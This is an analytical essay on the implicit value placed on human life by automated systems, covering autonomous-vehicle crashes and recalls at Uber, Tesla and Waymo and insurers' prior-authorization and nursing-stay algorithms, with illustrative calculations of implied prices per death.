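In Tempe, the operator spent about a third of the drive looking down towards a phone that was streaming video. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash, so the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which drugs may have influenced. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in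 2023.

Uber had good reason to doubt that the operators in its self-driving cars were watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. In autumn 2017 the company stopped putting a second person in each car, which let it run more cars.

That staffing decision is also a trade-off between money and lives. If a second person costs $25 an hour and the car averages 20 mph, the extra cost is $1.25 a mile. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, a second person is worth the expense if they prevent at least one death every 11 million miles. American roads have about one death per 80 million miles, so the expense would be hard to justify in an ordinary car. But Uber's fleet had driven only about 3 million miles when one of its cars killed Herzberg. One death is too few to estimate a rate, but it is a reason for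 concern.

The delay itself can be reasonably defended because needless hard braking can hurt people. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying an action may make technical sense in software that still makes many mistakes, but objected that Uber had removed other protections at the same time. The car was also a prototype with a human backup, so its settings are weak evidence of those companies use in cars that carry passengers without a driver.

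After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and raised the jerk limit to 20. It left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing only at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so it had not shown that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

Uber also changed the software to keep track of where an object had been and to account for people crossing mid-block. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. The failure to predict her path therefore probably mattered more than the delay. A car that detects a danger early can slow down gently, so its limits on hard braking don't apply.

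### Tesla's rolling stops

Regulators sometimes find a setting that puts lives at risk before anyone has died from it. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that the driver is supposed to supervise at all times. Drivers could turn on the rolling stop in a menu, but it worked only if the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, but disabled it with a software update after meetings with NHTSA, the road-safety agency.

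Tesla deliberately let its software make rolling stops, trading safety for time. If a rolling stop saves two seconds, that time is worth 1.1 cents at $20 an hour. At $14.2 million per death, the saving outweighs the added risk only if the rolling stop raises the chance of a death by less than about one in 1.3 billion. Tesla's conditions for rolling stops may have kept the risk that low on quiet streets, but its test fleet was too small to show it. The law also requires a full stop whatever the risk, so NHTSA could object without putting a price on it.

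The feature presumably appealed because many human drivers also roll through stop signs. comma.ai likewise judged openpilot's following distance by comparing it with human driving.

Tesla still lets drivers choose how assertively the car behaves. In October 2025 it added a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing Hurry profile. NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for information. The same month, the agency opened a wider investigation into whether Full Self-Driving was breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights.

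A faster driving profile implies a price for a life, even if Tesla never calculated one. Driving 10 miles at 70 mph instead of 65 saves about 40 seconds, worth 22 cents. A common rule of thumb is that road deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, which is an increase of about a third here. If the starting risk is one death per 80 million miles, the faster trip adds about one death per 24 million trips, so the implied price of a life is roughly $5 million. The driver who picks the profile gets all of the time saved, but other people on the road bear some of the risk.

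In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports, three of them from social media, with no crashes. The allegation concerns only how the taxis behaved, not why. The software might have failed to recognise the school zone, or it might have recognised the zone and allowed a higher speed anyway. Only the second would be a trade-off between time and risk.

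### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA for its recall of 3,067 vehicles, explains that Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A waiting car could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move out of its way. This courtesy to the bus thus took priority over the rule that protects the children getting off.

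The courtesy rule had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, which began with an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that release, the software started to classify the vehicle as blocking buses. Reviewing the priorities once, before launch, would therefore not have been enough, because a badly ordered pair of rules can be harmless for years until an engineer changes another part of the program.

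This filing came closer than Waymo's others to exposing a life-cost parameter. It disclosed which of two goals the software prioritized in a particular situation, and that the other goal was safer. It did not disclose a numerical weight or whether the software uses one here. Waymo's engineers could have written a fixed ranking, or the ordering could have come from a cost function like the one in Baidu's published code.

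Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. It finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. The company believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving.

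At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo. An audit of only the planner's weights would have missed the assistant's error. How long Waymo trains its assistants and how many cars each one handles could affect children's safety as much as those weights do.

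In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's recall had stopped its vehicles from violating school bus safety rules. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo disclosed less about its priorities in its other 2026 recalls. In May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes around San Francisco where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing for 3,871 vehicles, attributes such events to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Giving too much priority to other hazards trades one danger against another, with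 no obvious saving of time or money, and failing to recognise the zone involves no trade at all. The update addressed both possible causes and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, which gives up some time for safety.

On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove into it at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers the recall of 3,791 vehicles over flooded roads, does not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. The software might have underestimated the danger or given too much weight to continuing.

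As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather where they were more likely to meet deep water on fast roads, giving up some fares to lower the risk. Deciding when to suspend service may be the largest trade-off between money and lives that a taxi company makes, and it is not part of the planner.

Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November 2026, days after California barred its cars from freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The cars had again entered closed freeway lanes, and had also failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. These descriptions of the cars' behaviour are not enough to work out any price the software put on human life.

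### A good average

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also said that its cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the statement.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rates of the company's cars with those of human drivers in the same cities. They used Waymo's driving up to January 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death.

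Waymo employees wrote the paper, but it was peer-reviewed, and outsiders can check much of it because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA. Human crash rates are harder to measure because many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. An error in that estimate would be unlikely to erase differences this large. The study could not show how much Waymo reduces deaths, because at the national average of one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over the same distance.

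Even a perfect count of deaths would not show how the software trades time against risk. Suppose a company's cars cause one death per 400 million miles, 80% fewer than the national average, and a more cautious setting would halve that rate, averting one death every 800 million miles. If the setting added three seconds to every mile, it would use about 670,000 hours of passengers' time over that distance, worth $13.3 million, and a company could reject it while valuing a life at nearly the Department of Transportation's figure. If it added only 0.3 seconds, rejecting it would imply valuing a life at less than $1.3 million, but the company would report the same 80% reduction in both cases.

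A crash rate depends on both how well the car drives and how cautious the company wants it to be. Better sensors can make a fleet much safer than human drivers even if the company accepts little delay for the sake of safety. To separate the two, an outsider would need to know how much time the cautious setting adds to trips, or compare crashes before and after the company changed it. The company has that information but little reason to publish it.

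### Whose risk falls

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to judging these cars by total harm alone. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen argue that a safe car must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently in particular situations. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 90 vehicle occupants and 10 pedestrians a year, and a driverless fleet would kill 30 occupants and 20 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but pedestrian deaths would double, and many of those pedestrians would never have chosen to use the service.

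The opposing argument is that the fleet would save 50 people in that city, and that refusing it would mean accepting their deaths to keep the risk evenly spread. Kalra and Groves made a version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for the research organisation RAND. In most of the futures they modelled, introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

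That reply seems right about whether to allow the fleet at all, at least if the gain is large and nobody can fix the uneven risk soon. It is a much weaker defence of a particular setting. With the school buses, Waymo could either let its cars keep moving off too early or update their software, and the update would preserve nearly all of the benefit to everyone else.

Waymo's published figures show safety gains for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for everyone else, so its record is not the kind that worries Koopman most. But stops beside a school bus are a tiny part of the 56.7 million miles covered. If the risk to children at those stops doubled, the overall pedestrian figure would barely change, and without a collision it would not change at all. Police citations and Waymo's own monitoring of its cars revealed the fault, and cameras on Austin's buses recorded the January incident.

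Before Waymo's safety board decided on the school-bus recall, it looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That rate helps estimate the danger, but it is a poor standard for the software. People pass stopped buses because they are impatient or not paying attention, and five of them did so in Austin that morning. A driverless car can wait every time, with a delay of perhaps half a minute.

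## Prior-authorization algorithms: leaked documents and payment contracts

American health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for. Most of the evidence about the software's settings comes from former employees, leaked documents and court filings, unlike Uber's braking limits, which crash investigators got from the company itself.

Under prior authorization, a doctor has to get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment, or the insurer won't pay for it. Patients can still pay for the treatment themselves, but few people can afford an operation or a course of radiotherapy.

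### The case for asking first

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reports that insurers point to studies in which 20% to 45% of some treatments were wasteful or ineffective. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of all health spending. Specialists had advised doctors not to use PET scans for routine checks on patients without symptoms, but 39% of physicians did so for more than half of their patients, according to *Reimagining Prior Authorization* (Gratias, 2022), a presentation for the review company EviCore. A needless scan costs money. It also exposes the patient to radiation and can lead to a biopsy of something harmless, so refusing to pay for it may make the patient safer.

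Insurers also refuse care that patients should get. Medicare Advantage plans are run by private insurers, which deliver Medicare benefits for a fixed payment per member. In 2022 federal investigators found that 13% of the denied requests they reviewed from these plans met Medicare's own rules, according to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*. Most of the denials were presumably correct by those rules, so the dispute is about how many wrong denials an insurer should accept to stop the waste.

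### EviCore's dial

EviCore reviews requests for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. Cigna, itself a large insurer, owns it. In 2024 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum published an investigation of the company, using internal documents, company data and interviews with former employees, nearly all of them anonymous. They described the following process:

1. The doctor's office enters details of the patient and the proposed treatment.
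2. The software estimates the chance that EviCore would approve the request.
3. If that score is high enough, the software approves the request at once.
4. If not, the request goes to nurses and doctors, who check it against EviCore's guidelines. Only a doctor can refuse it.

Five former employees said EviCore could adjust the software, which some insiders called "the dial", to send more requests to reviewers, and that this led to more denials. In their example, a cut-off of 75% sends few requests to review, while 95% sends many more.

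The table shows how this might work for 1,000 requests. All the numbers are invented, apart from the two cut-offs.

| Score | Requests | Share that reviewers would deny | Denials with the cut-off at 75% | Denials with the cut-off at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 700 | Not reviewed | 0 | 0 |
| 75% to 95% | 200 | 15% | 0 | 30 |
| Below 75% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 50 | 80 |

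Moving the cut-off raises the number of reviews from 100 to 300 and denials by 60%, even though the guidelines and reviewers stay the same. The 30 extra patients who are refused treatment would have been approved automatically at the lower setting.

A Cigna spokesperson replied that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors. That is consistent with the former employees' account. Software that can only approve requests still affects the number of denials, because every request it doesn't approve goes to someone who can deny it.

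Some of the extra denials may also be right. If a doctor orders a useless scan and the request scores 90%, only the higher cut-off gives a reviewer the chance to stop it. The more serious allegation is that EviCore chose the setting for reasons unrelated to patients' need for treatment. Former employees said the company adjusted the software when it wasn't saving enough to justify its contracts, sometimes without its clients' knowledge. EviCore would also approve more requests if an insurer asked it to after doctors or employers complained about denials.

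The score predicts what EviCore would decide and doesn't measure that need either. If the guidelines are too strict about a cancer treatment, requests for it will probably score low and go to the reviewers who apply those guidelines.

### Contracts that pay for savings

EviCore promised insurers a 3-to-1 return, meaning that each dollar they spent on its services would save them three dollars on care and other costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that it charges $50 per request and that each denied treatment would have cost $2,000. For the 1,000 requests in the table, the insurer pays $50,000 and expects to save $150,000, which takes 75 denials. A 75% cut-off produces 50 denials and saves only $100,000, while a 95% cut-off produces 80 denials and saves $160,000, enough to keep the promise. In a case like this, the return promised by the sales team more or less determines the cut-off before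 any patient's request comes in.

Some savings come from doctors making fewer requests rather than from denials. EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid programme in 2019 that requests for radiology scans had fallen by 16%, and requests for heart scans by 38% in a little over a year. The company calls this the "sentinel effect" and attributes it to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate procedures. Doctors say that fighting EviCore is so tiresome that they stop making legitimate requests. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the number of requests doesn't show how much each contributed. A Vermont spokesperson said the state did not consider EviCore's recommendations unfair or unsound.

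Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate. Others sign "risk contracts", under which EviCore takes over responsibility for paying claims. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore cuts that to $9 million, EviCore keeps the $1 million difference or splits it with the insurer. A former executive said profit margins on these contracts were "exponentially higher".

Cigna's spokesperson said that the teams who develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers, to prevent conflicts of interest. This may protect a reviewer from pressure to refuse a particular patient. It does much less to prevent a conflict of interest in setting the cut-off, because it doesn't separate the people who build the software from the people who sell its savings.

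The break-even rule gives a rough idea of the price this could put on a life. Suppose that each extra denial saves $2,000, that 13% of them block care the patient needed, as in the Medicare Advantage investigation, and that going without this care raises the chance of death by 1 percentage point. The implied price is

$2,000 / (0.13 × 0.01) = about $1.5 million per death averted

An insurer that asks for the higher cut-off is then accepting one more death for every $1.5 million it saves, while the Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million. The 1 percentage point is a guess, and it is surely far too high for a scan of a sore back. If the denied treatments do more harm than good on average, the higher cut-off saves both money and lives.

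The few published figures on EviCore's denials don't show which of these is closer to the truth. In Arkansas, which makes companies publish their denial rates, EviCore has refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021. The rate for Medicare Advantage plans was about 7% in 2022. EviCore specialises in expensive procedures, which insurers have more reason to question, so its rate might be higher even with a lenient cut-off.

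### Little John Cupp

In autumn 2021 Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder from Ohio, became short of breath and his feet and ankles swelled. An ultrasound showed that his heart was having trouble pumping blood. His doctor asked for approval to perform a left heart catheterization, which uses a thin tube passed into the heart to check for blocked arteries. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, had outsourced the decision to EviCore, which twice refused the request as not medically necessary.

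Instead, the doctor gave Cupp medication and ordered a nuclear stress test, which measures blood flow through the heart. EviCore approved the test, and Cupp had it on 2 March 2022, almost three months after the first refusal. It showed that his heart was pumping even less blood than before. He died of cardiac arrest the next night, before learning the result.

ProPublica asked four heart specialists to review the case. Three considered the catheterization appropriate, and one expert thought it might have saved Cupp's life if done when his doctor first ordered it. The fourth would not have recommended it. Cupp had not complained of chest pain, and she thought the stress test suited his symptoms better. EviCore and UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss the case, although Cupp's daughter offered to waive medical privacy.

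There is no evidence that the dial affected Cupp. Nobody has published the score for his request, and it may have been low enough to send the request to a reviewer at any setting. The case is better evidence about EviCore's guidelines, although the experts disagreed about those.

The amount of money at stake in such a decision can be small. A catheterization usually costs about $3,500 and a stress test about $315, a difference of $3,185. At $14.2 million per death averted, the catheterization is worth the extra cost if it lowers the chance of death by more than about 1 in 4,500. It also carries some risk of its own, which a doctor would have to subtract from the benefit.

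Cupp's daughter sued, but her lawyer later dropped the two companies from the case. Lawsuits against employers' health plans have to go to federal court, where an insurer at fault pays only the cost of the treatment it refused. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $3,500 examination risks paying only $3,500 even if the patient dies, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it almost no reason to consider the risk of death.

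### What inspectors can find in the files

Connecticut's Insurance Department reviewed 196 EviCore files, found more than 77 violations and fined the company $16,000 in 2024. That is roughly $200 per violation, much less than an insurer saves by refusing one catheterization. The department found no problems at Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor.

A 2018 federal audit of Health Care Service Corporation, an insurer that used EviCore, dealt more directly with patients' safety. It found "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients, partly because EviCore had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date. EviCore retrained its staff. Inspectors can catch outdated guidelines by reading case files and comparing the reason for each denial with current medical evidence.

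Moving the cut-off can increase denials without any such mistake. In the invented example, each of the 30 extra denials could follow the guidelines, with the right form, a doctor's signature and a letter explaining how to appeal. An inspector who read all 30 files would conclude that EviCore had handled them properly. The files would not show that the software would have approved the same requests a month earlier, or for another insurer's members.

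Counting the denials in a sample of files wouldn't help much. Among 196 requests chosen at random, an inspector would expect about 10 denials with the lower cut-off and 16 with the higher one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the cut-off rises from 75% to 95%, the share of reviewed requests that reviewers deny falls from half to 27%, because they see many more good requests. An inspector who looked only at reviewed requests might therefore think that EviCore had become more generous.

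To see how EviCore adjusts the cut-off for sending requests to review, an inspector would need the scores and the company's record of every change to the cut-off, with the date and client. A simpler test would be to run one batch of old requests through the software at each client's settings and compare how many go to review.

Even then, it isn't clear that the inspector could object. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that arbitrarily raising or lowering the number of reviews didn't appear to violate any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that reward lower spending, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request. State laws that require a doctor to make every denial wouldn't restrict the dial, because doctors already make every denial at EviCore.

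### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna used a different system for its own members. PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks claims after treatment. It compares the procedure with the diagnosis code on the claim. If Cigna's policy doesn't cover that procedure for that diagnosis, PxDx sends the claim to a Cigna doctor to sign off on the denial.

A 2023 ProPublica article reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. A class action filed that July alleges that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims this way, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. At 1.2 seconds each, a doctor could deny a batch of 50 claims in one minute, or 3,000 in an hour. A former EviCore doctor said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. At a hypothetical $150 an hour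 for a doctor's time, a review would cost $10 at EviCore's pace and 5 cents at the alleged PxDx pace.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, the company says it designed PxDx to speed up payment for covered care. It says its doctors could work quickly because they relied on policies that already state when each service is necessary, and that they would overturn a denial if an appeal supplied better information. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

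The speed is less damning if a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, because a doctor may then need only a moment to see that the claim doesn't qualify. But a patient's notes may contain a good reason for the test that the diagnosis code leaves out, and no doctor can find it in 1.2 seconds. The time Cigna allows for each claim therefore affects how many it wrongly denies. The immediate harm is usually financial, since the patient has already had the test, but someone with a large unpaid bill may well put off the next one.

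In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the class action proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. He dismissed the claim that Cigna owed the patients their benefits. The patients can still argue that Cigna failed in its duty to act in their interests and broke a California rule requiring licensed physicians to decide what is medically necessary. Three of the six named plaintiffs had no standing to sue. A fourth left the case in August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

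Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The California court had set a trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar suit is under way in Connecticut. The plaintiffs are seeking documents that show why Cigna adopted PxDx and how much money it gained by doing so. If those documents come out at trial, they will be much better evidence of how the company weighed cost against care than the denied claims are.

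### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The government has now adopted a savings-based contract too, and has published the formula. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for treatment directly, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. One company in each state reviews authorization requests with the help of AI. A doctor can still give the treatment without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

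CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains what the company earns for each denial that stands:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on that treatment in the area. The discount is the share of claims Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the company earns nothing for savings that would have happened anyway. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score.

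For a treatment with a benchmark of $10,000 and a discount of 10% (both hypothetical), a denial earns the company $10,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $2,250 at the top quality score and $2,025 at the lowest. An approval earns nothing at either score. A company with the lowest score could therefore make up the lost income by issuing about 11% more denials.

CMS has built in several safeguards:

- A clinician must confirm that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules before the company denies it on those grounds.
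- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. If the company approves it within 120 days, it gets no payment for the first denial.
- If a patient or doctor wins an appeal, the company has to return any payment it has had for that case.
- Doctors who have made at least 10 requests and had at least 90% of them approved can skip the reviews. The company may lower that 90% but not raise it.

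According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes these rules will give companies no incentive to deny requests, only an incentive to decide correctly the first time. The agency can also cut a company's payments or remove it from the pilot. The incentive to deny is weaker than in Medicare Advantage, where an insurer keeps everything it saves on a denied treatment, rather than the quarter that companies keep in the pilot.

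CMS's claim still seems too strong. The company loses its payment for a wrong denial only if somebody challenges the denial and wins. If the doctor gives up, or the patient is too ill to appeal, the company earns as much for a wrong denial as for a right one. The exemption has a similar weakness, because the company's decisions determine whether a doctor reaches the 90% required for it, and the company can't earn anything from denying an exempt doctor's requests.

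### The first months of WISeR

Hannah Neprash and colleagues compared use of these services in the six states with use elsewhere, before the pilot and during its first six months. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use of services* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to other states, and the other services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which is good evidence that the reviews caused the drop.

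The effect on injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, the companies may have fixed their early problems, and some patients may have had their injections late rather than not at all. Hospitals in Washington said that procedures that used to take two weeks now took four to eight, according to a report from Sen. Cantwell's office. The researchers could not tell whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it, and no one can judge whether the savings were worth it without knowing that.

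The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS for records of the pilot and has released about 1,000 pages. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, denied more than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS shortly before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. A patient's chance of getting an injection under traditional Medicare, a national programme, may have depended heavily on which company reviewed requests in their state.

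Virtix uses AI only to approve requests and leaves every denial to a physician, the company told The Spokesman-Review. EviCore makes the same defence, and neither company's version reveals how many requests the software declines to approve or who chooses that number. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had failed at first.

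Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. It took responsibility for the backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS also questioned Virtix's "denial patterns". The letters don't establish that any patient lost needed care.

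Few of the services in the pilot are likely to decide whether a patient lives, so for now the formula mostly trades money against pain. But a June 2025 CMS planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions. If CMS added them, the company would still earn a quarter of the averted spending, less the discount, and the formula would not account for the patient's chance of dying without the treatment.

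Congress may end the pilot first. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026 currently funds the pilot.

### Why life insurance is different

Life insurers also use algorithms that combine money with the chance of death, but these algorithms don't decide who is saved. Suppose a model gives a 40-year-old a 0.2% chance of dying in the next year. A policy that pays $500,000 then has an expected cost of $1,000, to which the insurer adds expenses and profit. If the estimate doubles, the premium roughly doubles, but the customer is no more likely to die. The $500,000 is the amount the customer chose to leave to their family, and the insurer isn't giving up any safety to save money. A bad model can be seriously unfair, because it can overcharge people or leave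 a family without cover. But the model has no life-cost parameter unless the insurer also uses it to decide who gets something that lowers the risk of death, such as a free health check.

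## A nursing-stay prediction tool in court and before the Senate

Many older patients leave hospital too weak to go home and spend a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. For patients with Medicare Advantage, a private insurer decides how long to pay for the stay and keeps the money for each day it doesn't cover. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, uses software called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient will stay. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a federal lawsuit in Minnesota, patients and their families allege that the company also used the forecast to decide when to stop paying.

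Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family disagreed with the decision to stop coverage and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the insurance industry.

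### Two accounts of the same tool

naviHealth, the company that built nH Predict, began managing nursing stays for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020. The software compares a new patient with a database of about six million past patients. It estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need, how far they will recover, how likely they are to go back to hospital, and where similar patients went afterwards.

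UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use these estimates:

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the forecast to prepare for the patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home.
2. The coordinator also uses it to help choose the dates for checking whether the patient still needs the facility.
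3. On each date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators cannot deny coverage.
4. The medical director, who is a physician, applies Medicare's rules to that patient and decides without relying on nH Predict.

About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors. The company says coordinators have not used the tool in deciding on admissions since May 2023, which implies that some did before.

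The plaintiffs say the forecasts replaced medical judgement. In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), they allege that naviHealth treated the software's "recommendations" as decisions and disciplined or fired staff who did not follow them. They list patients whose coverage ended after about 8 to 19 days, including Frank Perry, whose coverage for four stays ended after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. UnitedHealth denies the allegations about staff.

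Short stays alone don't show who was right. Medicare covers a nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it elsewhere, so someone who is still frail may no longer qualify. Traditional Medicare pays these facilities by the day, which gives them a reason to keep patients longer than necessary. A long stay also exposes an elderly person to infections.

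But even on the company's account, the tool can affect how many patients lose coverage, because it helps to set the review dates. Suppose a patient needs 28 days of care and each review carries a 10% chance that a physician will wrongly end coverage. With weekly reviews, the patient has three reviews before day 28 and a 27% chance of losing coverage too early. With reviews twice a week, the patient has seven reviews and a 52% chance. As with EviCore's dial, a setting earlier in the process can change the number of denials even if a physician makes every one. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the final schedule using their own clinical judgement.

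### How a forecast becomes a spending limit

The most damaging allegation is that naviHealth set staff a 2023 goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days its algorithm projected. The health news site STAT reported the goal that year, based on internal company documents. According to Potter, staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor thought.

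This kind of forecast is roughly an average, and some patients need more than the average. Suppose ten similar patients stayed for 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24, 30 and 48 days. They used 200 days in total, so the software predicts 20 days for the next patient like them. If the insurer had stopped paying for each patient's care after day 20, it would have avoided paying for 42 days, all of them for the three patients who needed the longest care.

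A 1% target is less crude if it applies to a coordinator's whole caseload. For 25 patients each predicted to stay 20 days, the forecast is 500 days and the target allows 495 to 505. If one patient stays four weeks longer than predicted, the coordinator can meet the target only if other patients leave earlier than predicted, so the forecast becomes a budget of days shared among the patients.

Even with an accurate forecast, a coordinator would rarely meet that budget by chance. Patients in this example vary so much that the total for 25 of them would land within 1% of the forecast only about 7% of the time if nobody interfered. A coordinator who hit the target regularly would almost certainly be influencing when patients left. For 10,000 patients, the variation mostly cancels out, and an accurate forecast would meet the target more than 90% of the time without pressure on anyone. The effect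 of the 1% target therefore depends heavily on whether naviHealth applied it to individual employees or to the company as a whole. The threat of discipline suggests that it applied the target to individuals.

If the insurer did enforce such a limit, it would have an implied price. Suppose a day in the facility costs $500, so that refusing the 42 days saves $21,000. If those days would have lowered the three patients' combined expected deaths by 0.01, the price is

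$21,000 / 0.01 = $2.1 million per death averted

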